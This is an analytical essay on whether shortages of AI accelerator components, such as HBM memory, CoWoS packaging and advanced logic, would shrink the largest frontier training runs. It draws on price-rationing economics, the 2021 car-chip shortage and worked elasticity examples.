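# Do chip shortages reach the largest AI training runs? Price rationing and partial compute supply shocks

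## How a component shortage becomes a shortage of AI compute

Companies train and run large AI models on chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Since 2024, some components of these chips have been scarce, and manufacturers have made fewer accelerators than customers wanted to buy. The shortage matters for forecasts of AI progress because the developers of the most capable models (the "frontier labs") have relied on rapidly growing amounts of computing power, or compute.

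If accelerator output comes in 20% below plan for a year, one argument holds that the year's largest training run (the single training job that uses the most computation) would shrink by less than 20%. The best-funded labs would outbid other buyers, who would absorb most of the loss. Forecasts of transformative AI (systems with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution) should therefore move by less than the 20% figure suggests. To weigh that argument, it helps to know how a component shortage reduces chip output and how long it takes before a lab notices.

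### The parts of an accelerator and who makes them

An accelerator needs three scarce inputs. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the computing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, sits beside the dies and feeds them data. Advanced packaging joins the two. The leading process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places dies and memory stacks next to each other on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot reach that density. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large GPU dies with eight HBM stacks.

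Very few firms make any of this. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, handles about 90% of the world's leading-edge logic production, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI chips and compute. TSMC also does the CoWoS packaging. Only three companies make HBM at a globally competitive scale: the Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) traces HBM production to a handful of facilities in East Asia. An accident, blockade or power failure affecting a few sites could therefore stop a noticeable share of world output.

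Because every accelerator needs all three inputs, the scarcest one sets the number of finished chips. If suppliers deliver enough logic in a month for 120,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 110,000 and enough memory for 100,000, designers can ship 100,000. If a fire then destroys a tenth of the logic, enough remains for 108,000 chips and shipments do not change. If memory makers instead lose a fifth of their output, shipments drop to 80,000, and the surplus logic and packaging capacity has no immediate use. To interpret a headline such as "20% of production lost", a reader needs to know which part the factory made and how much spare supply of it there was.

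The scarcest part has also changed over time. Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS lines, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Logic was a softer constraint in those years, but its supply has since tightened. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that demand would push TSMC's 3-nanometre lines past 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). The same article adds that extra logic capacity would not solve the problem on its own while memory remains scarce. Other parts can run short too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck* reports that Intel has blamed its failure to meet demand for data-centre processors on a lack of packaging substrates, the boards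 that connect a chip to the rest of the machine.

A designer that is short of memory could make more chips from the same supply by shifting its mix towards chips that carry less, though this would reduce performance somewhat. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and its B200 carries 192, so by capacity the memory in two B300s would fill three B200s. In 2025, however, memory per chip rose, which made the HBM shortage worse.

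### From wafer to training run

Accelerators and their components pass through several companies before they are used in a training run. Component makers sell to, or manufacture for, a chip designer, chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. Server manufacturers then build the chips into racks, most of which go to "hyperscalers", cloud companies with very large data-centre fleets. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

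The labs own fairly little compute themselves. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab depend on what their parent companies allot them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that a large part of Google's compute does not go to DeepMind, because Google rents it out or uses it elsewhere in the business.

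Once a lab has the compute, it divides it among inference (running finished models, mainly to serve users), smaller experiments, and full-scale training. The largest training run can be a small part of the total. The largest that Meta disclosed in 2025, for a model called Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta already owned the equivalent of more than 700,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so the run used less than a twentieth of that amount.

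At least three allocation decisions determine how much a 20% loss of accelerators affects the largest training run. The chip designer divides supply among customers, the cloud company divides its share among tenants and its own products, and the lab divides its compute among uses. Any of these decisions can shrink or enlarge the loss before it reaches the largest run.

Component shortages also take time to affect accelerator shipments. Epoch AI assumes that foundries fabricate logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. HBM must be available when packaging begins, so designers need it at least 8 weeks before shipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a shorter lag for logic of 10 weeks, counted from the finished wafer, and its *FAQ* uses 12 weeks. These lags are all modelling assumptions based on public industry sources, and actual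 lead times vary by chip and quarter.

Installation adds a further delay, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence on its length is thin. Epoch models the gap between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre as about six weeks to six months, with a median of about three months. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, once reported an installation time of about three months and by late 2025 had cut it to "within weeks". Technical problems can make the delay longer. In early 2025, heating problems in the racks for Nvidia's GB200 chips reportedly held up many deployments for months after the servers had arrived.

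The central figures add up to a delay of about five months before a loss of memory output would reach data centres, and nearly seven months for a loss at the start of logic production. Across the full range of installation times, the delay for memory would be between a little over three months and about eight.

Stocks of parts would not lengthen the delay by much. Samsung and SK Hynix held less than ten days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, according to a KB Securities analyst quoted in Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. The analyst was also arguing that both companies' shares were undervalued, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Further down the chain, Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. On Epoch AI's central assumptions about what that sum contains, roughly $1.4 billion of it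 would be HBM for accelerators. Based on Epoch's figures, that is less than two weeks of world HBM output at the late 2025 rate.

### New chips and installed chips

When a factory stops producing, fewer new accelerators reach data centres, but those already installed keep running. The effect on the world's available compute depends on how large the flow of new accelerators is compared with the installed stock.

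To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory, so two chips with the same peak speed count the same even if one has twice as much HBM. This limitation matters when memory is the part in short supply.

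The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) put the world's stock of AI compute above 15 million H100-equivalents. Figures in Voronoi's infographic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply that chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone. These shipments were very large relative to the stock, but a 20% shortfall that quarter would have removed about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or no more than 6% of the installed total.

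Over a whole year the effect is bigger. Suppose the stock starts the year at 1 and is planned to triple to 3. A 20% cut lowers additions from 2 to 1.6, so the year ends at 2.6, about 13% below plan. More generally, if the stock would have multiplied by *g* over the year and additions fall short by a fraction *s*, the year-end stock falls short by *s* × (1 − 1/*g*). A 20% cut therefore lowers the year-end stock by 10% if it would have doubled and by 16% if it would have grown fivefold. The shortfall is larger when the stock is growing faster because old chips make up a smaller share of the total.

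The effect also depends on whether the cut persists. The table continues the tripling example for three years. The arithmetic is illustrative. It leaves out the retirement of old chips and assumes that nobody makes up the lost production.

| End of year | Stock on plan | 20% cut in year 1 only | 20% cut every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 (13% below) | 2.6 (13% below) |
| 2 | 9 | 8.6 (4% below) | 7.4 (18% below) |
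| 3 | 27 | 26.6 (1.5% below) | 21.8 (19% below) |

If supply is cut for only one year, rapid growth soon makes the loss small relative to the total stock of compute, but a permanent cut of the same size moves the stock towards 20% below the level it would otherwise have reached.

These calculations cover the world's total compute, but the largest training run does not draw on it evenly. Labs tend to put their biggest jobs on large clusters of recent chips, which are the chips a shortage delays. A lab that had planned its next run around a new cluster could therefore lose more than 13%. But a lab whose largest run occupies a twentieth of its fleet could in principle enlarge the run without any new chips. Which effect is stronger depends on the lab's priorities.

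### What counts as a supply shock

A partial supply shock is an event that cuts accelerator output below its expected path without stopping production, as in the 20% case above. Output can still rise from the previous year during such a shock, because the shortfall is measured against the expected path. In the tripling example, adding 1.6 instead of 2 still leaves the world with far more compute than it had in January.

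If a total cutoff stops new accelerators from arriving for a year, the stock in the example ends at 1 instead of 3, which is 67% below plan. Labs also have no new output to bid for, so a lab can grow only by taking over machines that someone else is already using.

Shortages can also arise without any loss of output, when supply grows but demand grows faster. Makers may then meet all their production targets and still turn customers away.

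The shortage of 2025 and 2026 is mostly of this last, demand-driven kind. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put it above 106,000 in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. By July 2026, TSMC's projected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the world HBM market grew from about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, although some of that dollar growth reflects newer, more expensive memory. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its chip shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

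Memory makers could not expand as fast as orders came in. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start up, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The piece includes forecasts that the shortage will last through at least 2027.

There are partial exceptions, but none amounts to a sudden drop in world accelerator output. Problems with GB200 racks in early 2025 kept the amount of compute in operation below plan for some months. From the end of 2024, US export controls largely cut Chinese buyers off from HBM. Buyers of ordinary DRAM have also lost supply outright, because every wafer that a maker moves to HBM leaves less memory for PCs and phones. HBM takes about three times the wafer area of standard DDR5 memory for the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron says the silicon gap between HBM and DDR5 is widening*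 (2026).

This limits what the recent shortage can prove. If the leading labs kept growing through 2025 and 2026, that is consistent with the view that money protects them from shortages. But they also created much of the extra demand, and total supply was rising quickly, so they could grow without any other buyer getting fewer accelerators than before. SK Hynix reportedly sold out its 2026 production and stopped taking new orders for its major memory products. A supplier in that position can meet all its existing contracts and turn away only new orders. If it suddenly lost a fifth of its output, it would have to under-deliver on existing contracts, and the events of 2025 and 2026 offer little evidence about whose deliveries it would cut first.

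## The argument that price protects the largest runs

A supplier that cannot fill every order can decide in several ways which customers to leave short. The argument that the best-funded labs would outbid everyone else assumes price rationing, in which the price of a scarce good rises until the buyers who value it least, or can pay least, drop out.

Suppliers can also ration chips without raising prices. They can fill orders in the sequence they arrived, cut every order by the same percentage, or favour the customers they know best or expect the most business from. A government can also tell them whom to serve. BITRE, a research bureau of the Australian government, notes that private firms often keep to their price lists when demand exceeds supply, and ration partly by waiting time.

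A lab's losses in a chip shortage depend heavily on how chips are rationed. If accelerator output falls 20% below plan and all buyers are cut equally, a lab's purchases also fall 20%. Its pass-through, the percentage fall in its purchases divided by the percentage fall in total output, is 1. In a queue, a lab's loss depends on when it ordered, regardless of how much money it has. If suppliers favour certain customers, a lab does well when it or its cloud provider is one of them. A government might reserve chips for its national labs, or it might put hospitals and the military first. Price rationing is the only method under which a lab's pass-through depends directly on what it is willing and able to pay.

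### What a price selects for

Willingness to pay reflects both how much a buyer needs something and how much money the buyer has. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, built a simple model that separates the two, to find out whether a market price or equal rations would better get a scarce good to the people who need it most. The model also shows who gets the good under a market price.

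In the model, each buyer purchases

x = A − Bλp + ε

units at price p, where A and B are constants that are the same for everyone. The term ε measures the buyer's need and averages zero. The term λ is the value that the buyer places on an extra dollar. It averages one and is lower for richer buyers, so a given price deters them less.

Weitzman's ideal is for each buyer to get what they would purchase if all incomes were equal, which is the average supply per person plus ε. Equal rations miss this ideal because they ignore differences in need, and the average squared error is V[ε], the variance of need. A market price responds to need but also to wealth, and its average squared error is B²p²V[λ]. The advantage of price over rations is therefore

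V[ε] − B²p²V[λ].

Prices allocate a scarce good better than rationing when buyers' needs differ widely, but wide differences in income favor rationing. Weitzman adds that, all else equal, a higher market price gives differences in income more weight. A worse shortage raises the price and so makes wealth matter more.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose A is 10, B is 1, and two buyers have the same need (ε = 0), but the richer one has λ = 0.5 and the poorer one has λ = 1.5. At a price of 4, they buy 8 units and 4 units. If supply then falls by a third, from 12 units to 8, the price has to rise to 6, and they buy 7 units and 1 unit. The richer buyer loses an eighth of its purchases and the poorer one loses three quarters.

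Weitzman wrote about consumers, but for companies λ can be read as the difficulty of raising another dollar. A lab that can easily raise capital resembles the first buyer, and a start-up nearly out of cash resembles the second. Whether a lab wins its chips through need or through wealth doesn't immediately change a forecast of the largest training run, but it does affect how long the protection lasts. A lab that outbids others because its compute earns more can keep doing so while its customers keep paying, whereas a lab that relies on generous investors can lose its advantage as soon as they become cautious.

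### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The 2021 car chip shortage is a useful test because carmakers, the buyers with the most to lose, did not simply outbid everyone else. They had cut their chip orders when sales collapsed in the first half of 2020. McKinsey's *Coping with the auto semiconductor shortage* says that carmakers did not increase their orders much when sales recovered later that year, while demand grew for chips for computers, servers and network equipment. A motoring article, *Chips with everything*, says that electronics firms had kept their orders in, and that carmakers had to wait behind them when they resumed production.

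By January 2021, the Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC were running at full capacity. EETimes' *Auto Industry Chip Shortages Reflect Wider Shortfall* (2021) reported that carmakers would have to wait behind big buyers such as Apple and Qualcomm. Growing demand was a large part of the problem, as in the accelerator shortage of 2025 and 2026. A U.S. Department of Commerce survey found that buyers' median demand for chips was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and that supply had not kept up.

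Carmakers produced nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. That comes to about $26,000 per lost car, far more than the missing chips would normally have cost. In a pure auction for chips, carmakers should have been among the last buyers to go without.

Price played some part. TechSpot's *TSMC reportedly auctioning off excess wafer capacity, despite backlog of orders* reported a rumour in March 2021 that Taiwanese foundries had sold spare capacity for the second quarter to the highest bidders, at a premium of 15–20%. Even if the rumour was true, the foundries auctioned only spare capacity, so customers with earlier orders would have kept their places without matching those bids.

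The German government reportedly asked Taiwan's government to press the foundries to help carmakers. *The Chip Shortage Crisis in the Automotive Industry* quotes a later statement in which TSMC said it had taken "unprecedented actions", including moving capacity to carmakers from customers in other industries. Capacity did eventually move towards buyers who were losing a lot of money, but it took months, and it is hard to tell how much of the shift was due to government pressure.

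The structure of the industry may also have slowed it down. TechHQ's *Connected vehicle makers face chip supply chain crisis* explains that carmakers do not deal directly with contract chipmakers. They buy from parts suppliers, which work with chip designers such as NXP and Infineon, and those designers place much of their production with foundries. A carmaker short of chips therefore could not simply offer TSMC a higher price.

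Frontier labs are in a similar position, since most of them rent chips from cloud companies that buy from chip designers. Their main advantage over the carmakers of 2021 is that their suppliers placed large orders early. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, according to Dylan Patel, head of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. A lab that uses Nvidia chips can therefore benefit from Nvidia's priority with these suppliers without having to outbid other buyers for wafers.

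### The five premises

No single publication sets out the whole argument that price protects the largest runs. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a long interview from March 2026, comes closest, although he also gives several reasons to doubt it. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Scarce supply goes to the highest bidder.
2. Frontier labs will pay more for compute than most other buyers.
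3. They can raise the money.
4. Enough other buyers remain for them to displace.
5. Labs protect their largest run ahead of their other uses of compute.

Some parts of the supply chain allocate more of their supply to the highest bidder than others. The rental market comes closest to an auction. Nebius, a company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, auctioned computing capacity in October 2026. Ko's *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* reports that its chief revenue officer said afterwards that the price per megawatt kept rising. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that Nvidia told investors the following month that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying up to twice the original price. Patel says AI labs take advantage when older contracts expire, because the chips become available to whoever will pay most.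 Some labs have signed for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour for two to three years, while he puts the cost of deploying an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years.

Memory makers have also relied heavily on higher prices to ration supply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue rose 369% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. This implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier, though some of the rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive types of memory.

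TSMC, by contrast, is not raising prices in response to the shortage, Patel says. It gives capacity to customers that commit early to orders they cannot cancel, and it prefers steady products such as ordinary server processors to fast-growing AI chips. Google could surely have paid more for wafers in late 2025, but in Patel's reconstruction it asked TSMC too late and learned that 2026 was sold out, with perhaps 5–10% more available.

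Money is not always enough to secure memory either. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* recounts a fund manager's story that Elon Musk, seeking chips for Tesla, offered Samsung a long-term purchase commitment and then financing guarantees for new factories. Both times, Samsung's chairman replied that everyone else was offering the same. The article also describes W5 Technologies, a small American defence supplier that lost a shipment of servers to what the seller called a "more important order". A company official said the manufacturer had ranked W5 below major corporations and large data-centre operators. Such favouritism would help the companies that supply frontier labs, but it is allocation by relationship, so a lab without such a supplier would not benefit.

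Resale can bring price back into the allocation later. Weitzman noted that people gain from being allowed to trade ration tickets, because those who give up a ration are paid for it. Similarly, a company that got its accelerators by ordering early can rent them to a lab that ordered late. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing power from Musk's SpaceX, even though the two compete in AI. Such deals require a willing owner, and Meta considered supplying chips to Anthropic but decided against it for the time being.

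The debate over chip export controls includes a similar disagreement. Some critics of the controls argue that if total compute stays limited, buyers with the most valuable uses will pay enough to meet all their needs, wherever the chips come from. Defenders reply that the chip market is not frictionless, because very few firms can make chips, the expertise takes decades to build, and governments block some sales. That debate is about which countries get chips, so its conclusions do not carry over directly to a single training run. The critics' claim is also stronger than the one here, because a lab can have some protection without getting all the compute it wants. But the defenders' point about friction applies to training runs too, and the experience of Google and the carmakers supports it.

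Labs might pay more than other buyers for chips because they can earn more from each one. Patel points out that an H100 produces more and better output with a recent model than it did with GPT-4, and concludes that the chip is worth more today than three years ago. By the same reasoning, the company with the best model can earn the most from each chip and can afford the highest bid. Hindustan Times reports that as labs took up the available compute, cloud providers began asking start-ups for multi-year contracts with upfront payments often as high as 30%.

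Google, Meta and Microsoft are much harder to outbid because they have plenty of money and their own uses for accelerators. The labs also bid against each other. If one frontier lab takes compute from another, the labs as a group are no better protected, although the world's largest run may still be safe if the lab training it wins. Evidence about rents, contract terms and which buyers have dropped out can show how far the labs' advantage extends.

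Sellers also have to believe that a lab can pay. Patel recalls that cloud providers turned OpenAI down for about four months because they thought it lacked the money, then changed their minds once it had raised more. Labs' revenues and funding rounds affect whether this could happen again in a sudden shortage.

There may be fewer other buyers left to displace. Patel argues that chipmakers have already moved so much capacity from phones and PCs to AI that hardly any is left to shift, though he also expects falling phone sales to free more DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a projection that AI data centres will consume roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. How well price protects the largest runs depends on who buys each component and how much of the world's AI compute the labs do not yet use.

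Finally, a lab that has secured its chips may not give them to its largest run. Patel thinks labs are better off putting most of their compute into research experiments, because these make later models much cheaper to train. He also thinks labs have good reason to favour smaller models, which they can finish sooner and use in further research. How labs divide their compute, and what they cut when they run short, will show whether they put the largest run first.

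### From world compute to the largest run

A simple identity shows how these premises fit together:

largest run = world compute × lab's share × research share × run's share of research compute

All quantities cover the same period, such as a year. The lab's share is the fraction of the world's compute that it uses. The research share is the fraction of the lab's compute that goes to experiments and training instead of serving users. The last factor is the fraction of research compute that goes to the largest run. Keeping a run going for longer raises this factor, even if the lab uses no extra chips at any one time.

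Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents all year and a lab uses 10% of them, or 2 million. The lab gives half of these to research and a tenth of its research compute to its largest run. The run then uses as much computation as 100,000 H100-equivalents provide in a year. If world compute is 20% lower and these shares stay the same, that number falls to 80,000.

The lab can restore the run by raising any one of the other three factors by a quarter. It can increase its share of world compute from 10% to 12.5%, its research share from 50% to 62.5%, or the run's share of research compute from 10% to 12.5%. Raising all three by about 8% each would also be enough. The first four premises concern the lab's share of world compute, and the fifth concerns the two factors inside the lab.

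These options have limits. A single lab can take compute from any rival, but the frontier labs as a group can gain share only from other buyers. Within a lab, extra compute for the largest run comes from serving users or from smaller experiments. A lab can easily raise the run's share of research compute from 5% to 6%, but one that already gives half its research compute to a single run would have to make damaging cuts elsewhere to give it more.

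### A worked example

How much of a shortage the labs avoid by bidding depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall for each 1% rise in price. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose frontier labs together buy 40% of accelerator output and have an elasticity of 0.3, while other buyers take the remaining 60% and have an elasticity of 1.2. Suppose also that output falls 20% below plan and everyone pays the same market price.

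Let p be the new price divided by the old one. Total purchases have to match the 80% of output that remains:

0.4p^(−0.3) + 0.6p^(−1.2) = 0.8

In the solution, the price rises by about 32%. Labs buy about 8% fewer accelerators and other buyers about 28% fewer. The labs' pass-through is therefore 8% divided by 20%, or 0.4, and their share of output rises from 40% to 46%.

For small shortages, a simple formula gives roughly the same answer. If s is the labs' share of purchases, e their elasticity and f the elasticity of everyone else, then

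pass-through ≈ e / (se + (1 − s)f).

If e and f are equal, pass-through is 1, however high the price goes. Higher prices protect labs only if labs respond to price less than other buyers do. This protection shrinks as the labs' share of output grows, because fewer other buyers are left to absorb the loss. If labs bought 70% of output in the example instead of 40%, the price would rise about 52% and their pass-through would be about 0.6.

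In the example, labs pay 32% more per chip and buy only 8% fewer, so their total spending on accelerators rises by about 21%. That is a generous assumption, because a lab with a fixed budget could not increase its spending. If the price doubled, it could buy only half as many chips, so its elasticity is 1.

With an elasticity of 1 for labs and everything else unchanged, the price rises about 22%, labs lose about 18%, and pass-through is 0.9. Almost all the protection disappears. The little that remains comes from assuming other buyers cut their spending when prices rise. If they also kept their budgets fixed, the price would rise by 25% and everyone would lose 20%.

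The table compares four possible responses by the labs. Other buyers have an elasticity of 1.2 throughout.

| Labs' elasticity | Price rise | Labs' loss | Others' loss | Labs' pass-through | Change in labs' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labs buy the planned amount at any price) | 40% | 0% | 33% | 0 | +40% |
| 0.3 (base example) | 32% | 8% | 28% | 0.4 | +21% |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 22% | 18% | 21% | 0.9 | 0% |
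| 1.2 (same as other buyers) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 | −4% |

Price rationing therefore protects labs well only if their budgets grow when compute becomes more expensive. Labs spent more as rents rose during 2026, but booming demand for AI products caused both increases. A fire at a memory plant would raise prices without such a boom, so labs would probably find less extra money than they did in 2026.

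Labs might raise some of the money by charging their users more. Patel expected model developers' profit margins to rise a lot in 2026 because they had too little compute to meet demand. But with less compute, labs also have less to sell. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and would have added more with more compute. In a supply shock, a lab's revenue would grow only if higher prices outweighed the lost sales.

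A 10% price rise increases revenue only if use falls by less than about 9%. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has suggested that users are quite sensitive to price. ITHome reports her saying that the price of tokens, the units of text that models process, had fallen by nearly 60% since May 2026, and that this had stimulated use and demand for compute. If lower prices attract a lot of extra use, higher prices could drive a lot of it away. However, better models may explain part of the growth, so her remarks don't establish how sensitive users are to price.

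The alternative is to raise money from investors and lenders, who may become cautious during a shortage. Ko reports that borrowing costs for the cloud company CoreWeave had surged by October 2026 even though rents were rising. Labs with long-term fixed-price contracts would need less new money, since they would pay the higher price only for additional compute.

Chips that labs already have would reduce the effect of the cut in either case. If a lab had planned to triple its compute over the year, an 8% cut in new chips would leave it about 5% below plan at the end of the year, and an 18% cut would leave it about 12% below. If its largest run was due to take 10% of its research compute, the lab could keep the run at its planned size by raising that share to 10.6% in the first case and 11.4% in the second. Even a lab on a fixed budget could therefore protect its largest run by cutting back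 smaller experiments, if it thought the run was worth more.

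## Which buyers can be outbid for memory, packaging and logic

Accelerator designers can increase the total number of accelerators by outbidding phone makers for a component, but outbidding each other only changes which customers receive them. Either result can protect a frontier lab, though in the second case another AI company has to go without. The more of the scarce component buyers outside AI hold, the more of a shortage they could absorb.

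### How much of each component AI chips already use

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value. They took only about 12% of advanced logic, meaning wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes.

To estimate what the four companies used, Epoch starts with how many accelerators each sold, which it infers largely from revenue and average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds the parts and chips that built up in their inventories. It then uses each chip's design and typical manufacturing losses to work out how much logic, packaging and HBM all these chips needed.

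Epoch compares those amounts with estimates of world supply. It estimates logic supply at 3.2–3.5 million wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by wafer prices and scaling up to include other manufacturers. Reported monthly capacity gives 580,000–625,000 wafers for CoWoS, and Micron's estimates of the market's size give about $31.6 billion for HBM.

Many of these inputs are uncertain. Epoch's estimated shares are also probably slightly too low, because they leave out any inventories that Google and Amazon hold. But an error in the number of chips sold would raise or lower all three shares together, so it would hardly affect the large gap between logic and the other two components.

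That gap matters when supply falls. If AI buyers hold a share *a* of a component and a fraction *s* of its supply disappears, they can obtain at most the remaining 1 − *s*. When that is less than *a*, they lose at least 1 − (1 − *s*)/*a* of their previous supply. The table applies this formula to a 20% cut. It also includes a forecast by Chiam and colleagues that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers.

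| Component | AI buyers' share | AI buyers' smallest possible loss | Other buyers' loss in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, 2025 | 12% | 0% | 23% |
| TSMC 3-nanometre logic, 2026 | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| TSMC 3-nanometre logic, 2027 | 86% | 7% | 100% |
| CoWoS or HBM, 2025 | 90% | 11% | 100% |

In 2025, other buyers could have absorbed the whole loss of logic wafers by giving up less than a quarter of theirs. AI buyers as a group would have lost at least 11% of their CoWoS supply no matter how much they paid. The same holds for HBM unless memory makers can switch other production to it.

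### Packaging, then memory, then logic

When packaging was the bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, so a designer that wanted more had to take it mostly from another designer or wait for TSMC to expand. Their share fell to roughly 80–85% as TSMC added capacity, according to Epoch AI. Chiam and colleagues note that designers can also use specialist packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor for some of this work, and that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium have begun to use EMIB, a competing Intel process.

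The US designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it, partly because export controls had removed their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US rules closed off most of that market. The US designers were also buying far more, but because export controls freed part of the supply, the shift is weak evidence of how much they could have won by bidding alone.

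Phone and PC makers held much of the logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in those years because AI chip designers could expand their share by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories. In 2026, however, all the main accelerator families are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, and AI demand is rising faster than TSMC can build space for new equipment.

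Phone chips were due to take about 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 5% of these wafers to AI would yield about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, or about 300,000 more TPUv7s. Moving 25% would yield about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUv7s. The 1.5 million TPUs equal about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly three-quarters of what chip designers shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2025.

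Those extra chips would also need HBM and packaging. If AI takes 86% of 3-nanometre output in 2027, phone makers will have few of these wafers left to give up. AI's share would rise partly because phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, and accelerators that stay on 3 nanometres cannot use that capacity.

### Turning ordinary memory into HBM

Almost all HBM goes to AI, but memory makers can produce more of it by diverting DRAM wafers from ordinary memory. Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four as the industry moves to HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses.

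Making one bit of HBM uses the capacity for several bits of ordinary DRAM, which greatly reduces what AI gains when consumers buy fewer devices. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free about 7% of the world's DRAM in 2026. In bits, that is nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But the freed capacity would meet only about a quarter of that demand if each bit of HBM displaces three bits of DRAM, and only a fifth if it displaces four.

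Suppose an accident destroys 20% of HBM supply. On the same figures, consumer shipments would have to fall a further 19% to free enough ordinary DRAM to replace it if each bit of HBM takes the place of three bits of ordinary DRAM, or a further 25% if it takes the place of four. This assumes that the accident leaves ordinary DRAM production intact, that no other buyer takes the freed memory, and that makers can convert all of it.

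Besides DRAM dies, an HBM maker needs equipment to connect, stack and bond them, and this equipment may already be in use. A fault in one layer can spoil a whole stack, so the number of usable stacks depends on yield. New wafers also take months to pass through the factory. Even a large offer from a lab would therefore bring little extra HBM in the first months after an accident.

AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so AI companies' own demands compete for these wafers. Each central processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks has three times as much ordinary DRAM as in the previous generation. Chiam and colleagues expect growing server demand to more than offset the weakness in phones and PCs. They also think memory makers had already planned for a 10–15% fall in consumer shipments, so only a bigger fall would free memory that makers had not already assigned.

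Memory makers have less financial reason than they once did to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. In January, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reported analysts' forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 54–116% during the year, depending on the maker, and HBM prices only 1–22%. By March, according to Chiam and colleagues, profit margins on ordinary memory were close to or above those on contracted HBM. Buyers who wanted more HBM would probably have to pay more than existing contracts required.

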